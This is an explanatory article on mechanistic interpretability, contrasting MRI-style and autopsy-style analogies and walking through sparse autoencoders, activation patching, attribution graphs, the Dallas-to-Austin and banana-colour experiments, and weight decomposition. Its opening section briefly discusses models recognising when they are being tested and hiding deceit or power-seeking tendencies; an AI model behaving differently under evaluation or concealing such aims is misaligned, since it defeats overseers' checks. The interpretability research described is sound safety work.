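# Mechanistic interpretability compared with MRI-style and autopsy-style ways of understanding AI models

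## What do the MRI and autopsy comparisons mean?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain, in terms people can follow, the computation a trained neural network performs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's aim as understanding the mechanisms that underlie a network's capabilities. Writers who explain this work to outsiders, and quite a few of the researchers themselves, compare it to medical procedures. Some call it an MRI for AI, while others compare it to an autopsy. These comparisons raise different expectations, because an MRI is done on a living patient and may lead to treatment, whereas an autopsy looks for the cause of a death.

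Much of the interest comes from worries about safety. Developers mostly check a model by giving it tasks and watching what it does. This is less reliable if the model can recognise that it is probably being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Henry (2026), in *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, reports a university talk in which the physicist Barak Shoshany argued that testing alone cannot guarantee that a model has acquired the goals its developers wanted, especially when the model recognises the test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei (2025), who runs Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, likens looking for deceit in a model's outward behaviour to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one, which may be informative but shouldn't be relied on. A blog essay, *Neural networks and the human body*, compares research that looks only at a network's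 inputs and outputs with early medicine, which built theories of the body while ignoring what was inside it.

### Weights, activations and the tools for examining them

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers. Will Douglas Heaven writes in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* issue (2026) that GPT-4o, a model of about 200 billion numbers that OpenAI released in 2024, would cover 46 square miles, roughly the whole of San Francisco, if printed in 14-point type. These numbers are called *weights*, and training sets them. An algorithm runs enormous amounts of text through the network, measures how badly the network guesses each next word, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the guess. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same weights to turn every user's input into an output.

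Researchers call models "grown" rather than built because nobody writes their weights by hand. Amodei credits the phrase to Chris Olah, his co-founder at Anthropic and one of the first people to attempt a systematic account of a network's insides. Developers choose the architecture, the kind of data and the learning algorithm, but nobody designs the mechanisms that then form. In ordinary software, a feature such as tipping the driver in a delivery app is there because a programmer put it in. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg of Harvard gives the example of a tomato seed, which a person can plant, water and weed around without any idea of how the plant works.

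A running model produces a second set of numbers, called *activations*. Text enters as tokens, which are words or parts of words. The network turns each token into a list of numbers, often thousands long, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The layers compute the activations along the way, and researchers call the individual units that produce them neurons. The same weights produce different activations for different prompts. Heaven compares the weights to a skeleton and the activations to the electrical or chemical signals in a brain.

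Nearly all current language models are transformers, which keep one running vector, the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other positions, and an MLP, which works on one position at a time. Each part reads the vector *x*, computes *f(x)* and adds the result back, so the next part receives *x + f(x)*. Because every part adds to the same vector, a researcher who records it layer by layer gets a series of snapshots of the computation in progress.

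Working out what the snapshots contain is harder. Researchers first hoped that each neuron would stand for one thing, and in early image-recognition models some did. Amodei describes a car detector that responded to wheel detectors firing in the area below it. In language models, most neurons respond to a mix of unrelated words and ideas. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the network stores more concepts than it has neurons by having concepts share neurons. For instance, two neurons can store three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, though the concepts interfere somewhat when two are active together. So researchers now look for *features*, which are directions in activation space that stand for recognisable concepts. Their main tool has been the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rewrite activations as a long list of features, few of which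 are active at once. Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet this way, and Amodei thinks that even a small model may hold a billion or more concepts.

A *circuit* is a set of features or components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a step of computation. When a Claude model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activates a "Dallas" feature, which activates a "Texas" feature. The "Texas" and "capital" features then together activate "Austin".

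A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one concept from a model's activations. In its simplest form, it multiplies each activation by a learned number, adds up the results and classifies the concept as present if the total passes a threshold. A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers perform an *intervention*, in which they delete, replace or amplify part of the activations or weights and see how the output changes. *Steering* is an intervention that adds a chosen direction to the activations to shift the model's behaviour. The best-known example is "Golden Gate Claude", a version of Claude in which Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. Its responses included references to the bridge in unrelated conversations and even claims to be the bridge.

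Investigators can gather other evidence without looking inside the model. The *transcript* records the model's inputs, written reasoning, actions and outputs. The reasoning the model writes before an answer is its *chain of thought*. In a *counterfactual rerun*, investigators change one part of the input and run the model again to test whether that part caused the behaviour.

### Where the two images come from

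Interpretability researchers were comparing their work to anatomy well before people began calling it an autopsy. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning*, a rough note that he advised readers to take with a big grain of salt, Olah (2021) wrote that people who look inside networks are like "early anatomists performing the first dissections". He compared the distinctive patterns of weights in a network's later layers to tissues, components that specialise in one task to brain regions, and the many small features and circuits to tiny veins. In this analogy, the anatomist dissects a body to learn what is in it, not to find a cause of death.

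Amodei's essay of April 2025 popularized the MRI comparison, and he uses it in two ways. He first describes the field's long-standing goal as an MRI so precise that it "would fully reveal the inner workings of an AI model". Later he compares the MRI to a checkup, in which developers would examine a new model for a tendency to lie or seek power, for weaknesses that let users get past its safeguards, and for its general cognitive strengths and weaknesses. They would then treat any problems with further training and scan the model again, as a doctor might use a second MRI to see whether a drug is working. Amodei bet that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years, a forecast that other researchers contest. The two uses require different amounts of knowledge. A radiologist can spot a tumour without any theory of how the brain produces speech, so a useful checkup might be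 possible long before researchers can fully explain how a model works, or might never require such an explanation.

Heaven's article appeared in January 2026, in print as "The new biologists" and online as "Meet the new biologists treating LLMs like aliens", at a web address ending in "alien-autopsy". It compares mechanistic interpretability to an MRI that researchers run while the model carries out a task. It contrasts this with chain-of-thought monitoring, which it compares to listening in on an internal monologue. In the closing scene, the model is "splayed open" with probes and microscopes arrayed across its anatomy, but unlike the subject of an autopsy, it keeps filling the laboratory with notes about its plans and doubts. The article thus applies both the MRI and autopsy images to the same research.

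The most literal version of the MRI comparison comes from Jihoon Jeong, a researcher at the Daegu Gyeongbuk Institute of Science and Technology in South Korea who has a medical degree. *Model Medicine* (Jeong, 2026) proposes a clinical discipline for AI models and presents a working tool called Neural MRI, in which the M stands for "Model". Hospital MRI scanners produce several kinds of brain image, each sensitive to a different property of the same tissue. Jeong pairs five of these with existing interpretability techniques.

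| Scan | What it shows in a patient | What it shows in a model | Must the model run? |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Anatomy | Layers, attention heads, number of weights in each part | No |
| T2 | Fluid and swelling | Statistics of the weights, including dead or saturated regions | No |
| fMRI | Blood oxygen during a task | Activations for a given prompt | Yes |
| DTI | Nerve tracts, through the diffusion of water | Paths that carry information to the output, which the tool finds by corrupting activations | Yes, with interventions |
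| FLAIR | Lesions that fluid would otherwise mask | Irregularities, such as neighbouring layers with almost identical outputs | Yes |

The tool mostly gives new names to existing measurements, as Jeong acknowledges. It adds a routine for reading them together and a report in the style of a radiologist's, with findings, an impression and a recommendation. Jeong tried it on small open models from three families, Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, each with roughly three billion weights, mostly using the prompt "The capital of France is". The trials first revealed a problem with the idea of a healthy model. Gemma spread its activity across all its layers, Llama concentrated nearly all of it in the MLPs of its first two layers, and Qwen peaked early with a second round of activity in the middle. Whether Llama looks ill or Gemma looks wasteful depends on which one is treated as healthy.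 Hospitals can compare a brain scan with thousands of ordinary ones, but no comparable reference set exists for language models.

Jeong addresses this by comparing a model with itself under stress. In Gemma he altered ten components in three ways each, and none of the 30 alterations changed the word the model predicted. He interprets this as robustness, but the predicted word was "a", a generic continuation, rather than "Paris", so the test measured the stability of a filler word more than that of a remembered fact. After additional training to follow instructions, Gemma did answer "Paris", and 8 of 24 alterations changed that answer. The same kind of training reduced Llama's failures from 4 to 2 and left Qwen's at 3. Jeong concludes that a scan of the base model can predict how such training will turn out. This is better treated as a hypothesis to test on new models, because he used only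 six models and one prompt, and drew the rule from the same results it explains. He is more cautious about diagnosis, writing that Neural MRI cannot diagnose a model, just as a brain MRI cannot diagnose depression, because behaviour, instructions, surroundings and change over time all lie outside the scan.

Writers use these comparisons inconsistently. Amodei uses the MRI to describe what mechanistic interpretability should one day become, while Heaven thinks mechanistic interpretability already resembles one. Jeong classes mechanistic interpretability as anatomy and uses "MRI" for a toolbox that includes two scans of an idle model and one that works by deliberately damaging the model. Olah compares mechanistic interpretability to dissection.

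### Three kinds of examination

This research is better classified by when a model is examined and what the examination produces than by comparisons to MRI or autopsy. An examination may produce a reading of the model's internal state, identify a cause of its behavior, or describe the algorithm it uses.

Researchers take an *MRI-style reading* while the model runs. They measure its activations and infer something about its current state, for example that it is representing a certain country or treating the conversation as a test.

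In an *autopsy-style examination*, the investigator already knows what the model did and wants to establish what caused it. The investigator examines either a fixed model or the record of an incident.

*Mechanistic interpretability* can be done at any time. It describes the algorithm a network uses, meaning the steps that take it from input to output, and researchers test this description by intervening on the network.

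Suppose a model, asked for the capital of France, answers "Warsaw". A probe of its activations during the answer might show that the model is representing Poland. That could be correct without explaining why the model is representing Poland. An investigator reading the transcript afterwards might notice an earlier remark about Polish history, delete it, rerun the model several times and get "Paris" each time. This would identify a cause, but not what happened inside the model. A mechanistic interpretability researcher would look for the components that turn any country into its capital, and would test them by swapping one country's activations for another's.

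Jeong ran roughly this last kind of experiment on Gemma. He replaced "France" with "Poland" in the prompt, then put the activations from the original run back one component at a time to see which restored the original result. Three MLPs in the later layers restored the most, and the one at layer 22 had the highest score, 0.767. When he replaced the meaningful words with noise instead, the earliest layers mattered most.

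The experiment also shows how much the three kinds of understanding overlap. It records a running model, as a scan does, then cuts and replaces parts, as a dissection does, and it produces a fragment of an algorithm. Reverse engineering regularly needs both methods. A feature identified in a mechanistic study can also be used later to monitor the model during use, and an investigator who reruns an incident can record the activations that nobody saved the first time. The three kinds still differ in what their results claim, and therefore in what would refute them. A reading is wrong if the model was not in the stated state, a causal finding is wrong if the behaviour persists without the supposed cause, and a proposed algorithm is wrong if interventions do not have the effects it predicts.

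Chain-of-thought monitoring is separate from all three. It happens while the model runs, but it examines the transcript rather than the activations, so Heaven is right to distinguish it from MRI-style methods.

### How a model differs from a patient

Artificial networks are only loosely like brains. The science historian Matthew Cobb told Quanta Magazine that nervous systems "aren't wired up like that at all" (*AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, 2025). For the medical comparison, differences in what an examiner can do matter more, and nearly all of them favour the person examining the model. Olah, who was struck by how much easier his job was than a neuroscientist's, lists these differences in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021).

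Functional MRI measures the activity of neurons indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Neuroscientists can also record neurons directly, but only a limited number of them, for a limited number of stimuli. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise, and can return to the same neurons later and find them unchanged. Biologists work for years to map which neurons in an animal connect to which, and the map still leaves out how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. A model's weights give all of this information exactly.

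A model can also be copied exactly any number of times, so different researchers can study the same one. Two neuroscientists never study the same brain, and even one who finds an interesting neuron soon loses access to it. Olah and his collaborators all worked on one image-recognition network, InceptionV1, and knew unit 4c:447 as the car detector. The part of InceptionV1 that does early visual processing has about a thousand neurons, few enough to study one by one, while the comparable first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million. Language models have too many neurons to study this way.

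An autopsy of an AI model can include experiments, because the model can be copied and run again. A pathologist cannot revive a patient to see whether a different drug would have saved them. But if someone has kept a model's weights, input and settings, an investigator can reproduce the harmful behavior and rerun it many times with one detail changed. This advantage shrinks when the model was acting in the world. Web pages and the other programs it exchanged messages with change, so an exact rerun may be impossible even if the model is intact.

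Finally, an examiner can alter any part of a model and put it back. Neuroscientists consider it a major advance that they can switch some neurons off and on with light, but the equivalent is trivial in a network. Olah cites work by Hilton and colleagues that removed features from a game-playing agent, which made it blind to one particular enemy but left its other skills intact. He also cites Cammarata and colleagues, who rewrote a large chunk of a network from scratch and spliced their version into the model. Neural MRI makes its alterations during a single pass through the network and doesn't change the stored weights.

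Only people who have the model's weights get these advantages. As Henry points out, the model really is a black box to someone who can only exchange text with it through a company's interface. An outside investigator of an incident may therefore have only a transcript. People inside the company are in the position that Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* describes. The network is a simulation, and whoever runs it can inspect each neuron, its connections and its activity during any answer.

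Seeing a network's internals is different from understanding them, and Henry objects to the phrase "black box" because it conflates the two. He points out that biologists have had the complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*'s 302 neurons since the 1980s and still argue about what it does and why. In an essay on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olah explains the difficulty with networks by comparison with computer memory. Someone taking apart an unfamiliar program can usually count on most bytes in memory representing a single thing, partly because programmers find such layouts easier to think about. Training does not push a network toward such a layout for that reason. Before researchers can interpret its activations, they have to break them into pieces that make sense independently, without a list of what those pieces are. Brain imaging also has a history of confident misreading.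 In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn their own field with the example of a scan of a dead salmon that appeared to register human emotions.

Researchers disagree about how much of the meaning they have recovered so far. In autumn 2026 Nick Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, published a 26,000-word post arguing that networks may be far more legible than he and others had believed. According to a summary in *Media Monitor* (2026), his example was a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to both cars and cats. The neuron had seemed hopelessly tangled, but Cammarata now holds that it detects a V shape common to the two. Chris Potts of Stanford called the post little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's inner workings. All three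 can load the same network and read exactly the same activations for that neuron.

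## How does mechanistic interpretability recover a computation?

Anyone with a network's weights can record what a neuron does, but it is harder to work out why the neuron responds as it does and what later layers do with the result. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares this task to reverse-engineering software. Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary that a machine can run but people can barely read. Training produces the weights, which correspond to the binary, without anyone writing source code first. Olah wants to work backwards from the weights to something like the missing source code. In his comparison, features correspond to the program's variables and activations to its state at a given moment.

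Researchers find the parts of a network, find the connections between them, state the algorithm they carry out, and test that statement by intervening. For the car detector in InceptionV1, the parts are detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies. The weights make the car detector respond more to windows at the top and wheels at the bottom, so the algorithm is roughly "windows above wheels". Olah's team went furthest with curve detectors. Each receives positive weights from earlier curve detectors with a matching orientation and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. The team understood the circuit well enough to rebuild it from scratch. Olah suspects that a whole network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, so he proposes starting with small portions and extending them.

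*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) defines mechanistic interpretability explanations as those that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. *Model-level* means the explanation concerns the network itself, which takes in text and outputs a probability for each possible next token. A chatbot is a larger system that also includes a rule for picking tokens and perhaps a search tool or several models, so an explanation based on its chain of thought is system-level. *Ontic* means the explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, rather than convenient fictions that help people predict it.

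A *causal-mechanistic* explanation follows the process step by step from cause to effect, without gaps. This excludes correlations, such as explaining ice cream sales by the temperature. It also excludes explanations by purpose, such as saying that the heart exists to pump blood, and appeals to general laws. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) defines a *falsifiable* explanation as one that yields testable predictions.

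Ayonrinde and Jaburi require the intermediate steps of an explanation to match those of the network, which they call explanatory faithfulness. Predicting the right outputs isn't enough, because two programs can produce the same outputs in different ways. If one program adds two numbers digit by digit and another looks up the answer in a table, an explanation of the first would predict the second's outputs but be wrong about how it produces them. Most of the results below meet this standard only in part.

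The programme also assumes that people can understand the steps once they have found them. In the longer version of their paper, Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility of "alien concepts", which matter to a model's computation but which no human could grasp even with good explanations and tools. If networks relied heavily on such concepts, the programme might fail even with good methods. They conjecture that networks don't, but give no argument and ask others to prove or refute it.

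### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Superposition is the main obstacle to finding the parts. To see how it works in numbers, take the earlier example of three features that share two neurons. Draw the first neuron's activation on the horizontal axis and the second's on the vertical axis, and place the features 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.87)
- C = (−0.5, −0.87)

Neither neuron identifies a feature by itself. For example, the first is −0.5 for both B and C. But a later layer can detect a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction (multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results). When only A is present, the dot products are 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. If the layer then sets negative values to zero, as many networks do, it recovers A perfectly.

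When A and B are both present, their vectors add up to (0.5, 0.87). The dot products for A and B are then 0.5 each, half of what they should be, though C's is still negative. When all three are present at equal strength, the vectors cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features seldom occur together. Most concepts are absent from most text, so many features can share dimensions in a language model. Olah describes small artificial networks that fit only two features into two dimensions when every feature is always present, but as many as five when features are rare.

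A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the sharing. It takes an activation vector *x* and computes a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, from which it tries to rebuild *x*:

- Encoder: *f* = ReLU(*Ex* + *b*)
- Decoder: *x̂* = *Df* + *c*
- Loss: ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ *fᵢ*

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. *E* and *D* are matrices of learned weights, *b* and *c* are learned offsets, and *x̂* is the reconstruction of *x*. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature. The first term of the loss is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between *x* and *x̂*. The second is a sparsity penalty, which grows with the total strength of the active features and discourages the autoencoder from using many of them to rebuild *x*. A larger *λ* gives shorter, more readable lists of active features but usually worse reconstructions. Researchers also have to control the length of *D*'s columns,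 since otherwise training could reduce the penalty without making the features sparser, by shrinking every *fᵢ* and lengthening every column.

In the example above, suppose *E* and *D* both contain the three directions and the offsets are zero. When only A is present, the encoder outputs (1, 0, 0) and the decoder rebuilds the vector exactly. When A and B are both present, the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the rebuilt vector is half the correct length, a squared error of 0.25. Real autoencoders also leave errors, which can include concepts that have no feature in the dictionary.

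Researchers name a feature by reading the text passages that activate it most. Unlike a probe, which can detect only the concept it was trained on, the autoencoder does not need a list of concepts in advance. But it still relies on assumptions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out. Its users assume that features are directions and that few are active at a time. A second training run may also produce a somewhat different set of features.

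A label based on examples may also miss what the feature does in the model, so researchers intervene on the feature. In the most famous case, Golden Gate Claude, they amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model constantly mentioned the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature influences what the model writes about, but it doesn't show what activates the feature or which later components use it. Amplifying a feature so strongly may also have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use.

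### Activation patching

Researchers use *activation patching*, the method behind Jeong's experiment with France and Poland, to find which components matter for a particular answer. They save the activations from a clean prompt, then run a corrupted prompt twice, once unchanged and once with one component's activations replaced by the saved ones. If the replacement moves the output back toward "Paris", the component carries information that matters for the answer.

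The result depends on how far apart the two prompts were to begin with, so researchers normalise it:

effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

The score might be the raw score the model assigns to "Paris" minus the one it assigns to "Warsaw". Suppose this is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after patching. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75, so the patch reversed three quarters of the drop in score between the clean and corrupted prompts. An effect of 0 means the patch reversed none of the drop, and 1 means it reversed all of it.

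If one component passes the country to another, patching either may restore most of the answer, and the effects can add up to far more than 1. An effect of three quarters therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of the computation happens in that component. The test also shows only that the clean activation is enough to restore the answer. To see whether the model needs that activation, researchers put the corrupted one into the clean run. Even then, a component may look unimportant because another takes over when it fails. Patching thus identifies places worth studying, but researchers still have to work out what each place computes and how it affects the next.

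### Attribution graphs and the replacement model

Sparse autoencoders alone don't solve that problem, because MLPs lie between one layer's features and the next. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain that an autoencoder feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear response. Tracing a feature through an MLP therefore produces either an enormous circuit or one that mixes up what happens on a single prompt with what happens in general. They turned to *transcoders*, which take an MLP's input and are trained to predict its output using a wider layer in which few units are active. A transcoder can therefore replace a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder only redescribes the result.

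*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) extended this to all of a model's MLPs at once. Each feature in its cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and every later one. Replacing the MLPs with these features gives a *replacement model*. The largest one built for a small 18-layer transformer chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts the original got wrong and the easiest ones, where it was more than 80% confident.

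The stand-in disagrees with the original model too often to be a good basis for explaining a particular answer, so the team adjusts it for each prompt. They add error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real MLP's output, and they fix the attention patterns at their values from the original run. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the result a local replacement model, as opposed to a full one, which lacks these corrections. The local model's outputs match the original's exactly on that prompt, but it may still reach them through a different computation.

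An *attribution graph* maps this local model. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. The strength of a connection is the activation of the earlier feature multiplied by the weight that links it to the later one. For example, a feature with activation 2 contributes 1.2 through a link of weight 0.6. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. The team removes the weakest, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and reduces the share of the behaviour explained by about 20%. They then group similar features by hand, so the published diagrams simplify graphs that were already incomplete.

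Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind told MIT Technology Review that Anthropic is learning about such clones, not the more complicated models that people use. The article applies his point to sparse autoencoders, but it fits the replacement model better. Ameisen and colleagues found a case where the stand-in had a different structure. For the analogy "Zagreb is to Croatia as Copenhagen is to...", transcoders trained separately for each layer showed a chain of seven steps through "Copenhagen" features. The cross-layer version collapsed this chain into features in the first layer, which is easier to read but hides any interaction between "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features along the way.

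The team also measured how well the graphs predict the results of experiments on the original model. When they deleted a feature, the effects on other features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influences shown in the graph. One layer after a small change, the local model's response was similar to the original's, but the discrepancies grew quickly over further layers. The graphs are therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis needs its own test on the original model.

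### From Dallas to Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, with a transcoder of 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". A person would work out that Dallas is in Texas, then recall the capital of Texas. The model might instead have memorised the answer from seeing Dallas and Austin together often in its training data.

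The researchers labelled the important features and sorted them into groups. One route in the graph runs from "Dallas" to "Texas". On another, features for the word "capital" activate a group they called "say a capital", because it makes the names of capitals more likely as the next word. Both routes lead to "say Austin". The graph also shows a shortcut that bypasses Texas, so the model seems to combine the two-step route with something closer to memorised association.

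The researchers tested this account on Claude itself, fixing the labels and groups before looking at the results. First they suppressed one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal value. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

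Their most informative test replaced the middle step. They ran a second prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features that represented California. When they suppressed the Texas features on the original Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had gone straight from the city to a memorised answer, this swap should not have made it produce California's capital. The later part of the circuit must therefore be able to take a state as input and produce its capital. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but the researchers had to activate the new features more strongly, perhaps because those features fit less naturally into the circuit.

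Some of the agreement between graph and experiment is automatic. The team's procedure holds the activations before a chosen layer at their altered values, so in those layers the direct effects of an intervention are bound to match the graph. The team therefore puts most weight on changes in the model's output, and treats the answer "Sacramento" as stronger evidence than a drop in the activity of "Texas" features.

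An intervention can also test where in the text a step happens. Given a first line ending in "grab it", Claude completed a rhyming couplet with a second line ending in "rabbit". The graph contained features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The final word changed when the researchers suppressed these features and added one for "green" at the line break, but not when they did the same at other positions. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have lacked the features needed to show it.

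These are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Anthropic says that even a prompt of a few dozen words takes a person several hours to analyse, and that the method captures only a fraction of the computation.

Reconstruction error is one reason for the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a request with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and Claude refused. Nearly all the nodes for the scrambled words were error nodes. These influence other nodes but have no inputs or labels, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. By Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard, every important error node is a gap in the causal chain.

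Graphs also leave out inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. Claude has "can't answer" features, which other features suppress when a question is about a familiar person. Explaining why the model invents an answer requires knowing why these features were inactive. The researchers worked around this by pairing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin and looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair, but this requires knowing roughly what to look for.

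### Attention and the colour of bananas

Fixing the attention patterns left another gap, because a graph can then show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended to that position. A head compares the current position in the text with earlier positions, gives each a score, and copies information mostly from those with high scores. For example, when a passage about visiting Aunt Sally ends "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude continues with "Sally". The original graph correctly showed that "Sally" had appeared earlier, but so had every other word in the passage, so this doesn't explain why Claude chose "Sally".

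*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) closed part of this gap. A head computes its score by multiplying a query vector from the current position with a key vector from the earlier position. If each vector is a sum of features, researchers can expand the score into a sum over pairs of one query feature and one key feature, then rank the pairs by how much they contribute.

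In the Aunt Sally passage, the important attention heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the team removed the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name from the key, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted typical names for aunts. To get this effect, they had to alter between 3% and 10% of all heads. They guess that other heads compensate when one stops attending. Holding the remaining heads' attention fixed supported this, because they then needed to alter fewer than half as many.

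The same method produced the banana finding. According to MIT Technology Review, one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow, and another supplies the judgement that the sentence "Bananas are yellow" is true. The experiment was narrower than this account. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku two yes-or-no questions: whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and whether it is red. They expected the model to recall the colour of bananas and then compare it with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of this.

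Instead, they found two sets of attention heads that compare the stated colour directly with "banana". "Concordance" heads attend from the colour to "banana" when the two fit, and they feed a feature for plausible properties of things, which leads to "Yes". "Discordance" heads attend the same way when the two clash, and they lead to "No" through features for false statements. To test this on the yellow prompt, the team suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one, only in the input to these heads, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". Changing "No" to "Yes" took a stronger intervention, which might mean that several heads have to signal a match before the model answers "Yes".

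The same heads seem to check arithmetic. Given 18 + 5 = 23, they responded to the difference of five between 18 and 23, with no clear sign that the model had first worked out the sum. People sometimes similarly reject an answer to 24 × 4 because it is far too large, without doing the multiplication.

Kamath and colleagues did not trace how Claude names the colour when nobody suggests one. The broader claim, that models check answers and compute them by different mechanisms, also draws on other researchers' work with open models. If the claim is right, a model could give the correct colour when asked and still accept a false statement about it. Joshua Batson, one of the researchers, told the magazine that this is more like a book in which page five recommends pizza and page 17 recommends pasta than like a person contradicting himself.

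The team used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders to keep track of individual heads, but this made their account of the MLPs more specific to each prompt. The method also breaks down the score for each position without fully explaining why a head attends more to one position than to others. For a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, the team found the heads that attend to the option marked by a "correct answer" feature, but error nodes hid much of how that feature became active on 1945. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) presents another way to split attention scores into contributions from features, which also measures how much of each score remains unexplained.

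### Decomposing the weights

Features describe what a network's activations contain, but the weights do the computing, so some researchers look for the parts of the algorithm directly in the weights. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that this is the natural place to look because training writes mechanisms into the weights. The first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, split a network into components that add up to the original weights and selected a few of them for each input. It required a lot of computation and was sensitive to its settings. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the computation and made the method more reliable, but demonstrated it only on models slightly larger than before.

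The method that needs less compute splits each weight matrix into pieces that each read one direction *v* and write one direction *u*. Given an activation *x*, a piece computes the dot product of *v* and *x* and outputs that multiple of *u*. If *x* has no component along *v*, the piece could be deleted for that input without any effect. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, so the method can handle superposition.

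The hard part is deciding which pieces the model uses on a given input. If two pieces have large effects that cancel, deleting both changes nothing, so both look unnecessary, but deleting only one would ruin the output. The 2025 method guards against this by deleting random combinations of pieces, wholly or in part. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for the combination of supposedly unused pieces whose removal does the most damage, and train the decomposition to withstand that removal. This makes it harder for the decomposition to pass the test through cancellation.

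They applied this to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. Most of the pieces were interpretable, and many of those in the attention layers extended across several heads. For instance, one worked with others to detect phrases made of "it" and a form of "to be". This suggests that a single head is often the wrong unit to study. The pieces were about as interpretable as transcoder features and gave a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. They were also less prone to feature splitting, in which one concept breaks up into several narrow features. The team also edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts words for emotions, and the edit had the intended effect.

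This method is better for reverse engineering than attribution graphs because its pieces are parts of the model itself and it treats attention and MLPs in the same way. But GPT-4o, with about 200 billion weights, is some 3,000 times as large as the model studied here, and nobody has shown that the method works near that scale.

### Training models with simpler circuits

It may be easier to train an understandable model than to untangle an existing one. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained such models at OpenAI by forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

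The team trained these models on Python code and gave them 20 simple tasks, each with two possible next tokens. For each task, they removed as many components as they could while keeping performance at a set level, replacing each one with its average activation. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from the sparse models severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient for the tasks.

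One task was to close quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the first layer, one neuron detects that a quotation mark is present, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in a later layer uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second, which determines the closing mark. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, all shown in the published diagram. An attribution graph for a prompt of similar length can have hundreds of nodes even after pruning.

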